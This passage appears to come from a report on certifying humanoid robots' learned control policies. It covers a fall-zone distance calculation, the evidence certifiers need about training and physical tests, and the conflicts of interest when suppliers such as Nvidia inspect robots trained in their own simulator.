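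Another approach is to accept that the robot may fall and keep people out of its reach. Suppose the robot is 1.7 metres tall and needs three seconds to sit down. A person walking at about 1.6 metres per second covers 4.8 metres in that time. Adding the robot's height, a separate scanner would have to detect people at least 6.5 metres away and trigger the robot to sit. This protects people only if the policy works while the robot is sitting down. It also does little for a customer who wants a humanoid to work next to staff.

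For humanoids, evidence about the policy itself matters far more than it did for InnoCube or Astrobee. A certifier would want to know which floors, loads and pushes the training included, and to see many physical tests of how the robot recovers. Makers of commercial legged robots have little reason to publish such evidence. Under European law, most of them can assess their own machines, and the technical file is for the authorities, not customers. A robot's sales or hours of operation are therefore poor evidence that anyone outside the company has examined its policy.

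### Inspections by suppliers

Companies that supply the robot industry have begun to offer their own inspections. Nvidia, for example, launched Halos for Robotics in 2026. Nvidia also makes Isaac Lab, the simulator used to train the Astrobee policy, and sells the processors many robot developers use to train and run their policies. It therefore earns money when robots reach the market, and more when those robots use its products.

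The inspections are still useful, because Nvidia's engineers know the weaknesses of their simulator better than most outsiders and could tell a robot maker which results to distrust. But the inspectors would find it awkward to report that policies trained in Isaac Lab tend to fail on real floors, since that finding would reflect badly on Nvidia's own product.

A certifier who receives a report from such a scheme should first check what it covers. A thorough inspection of the processor and its software can still leave the policy unexamined. The report should identify the exact weights and list the tests that the robot failed. It also matters who chose the tests and whether the maker saw them in advance. If European law requires a notified body to assess the policy as a safety component, a supplier's inspection cannot replace that assessment, though the maker may submit the results as evidence.
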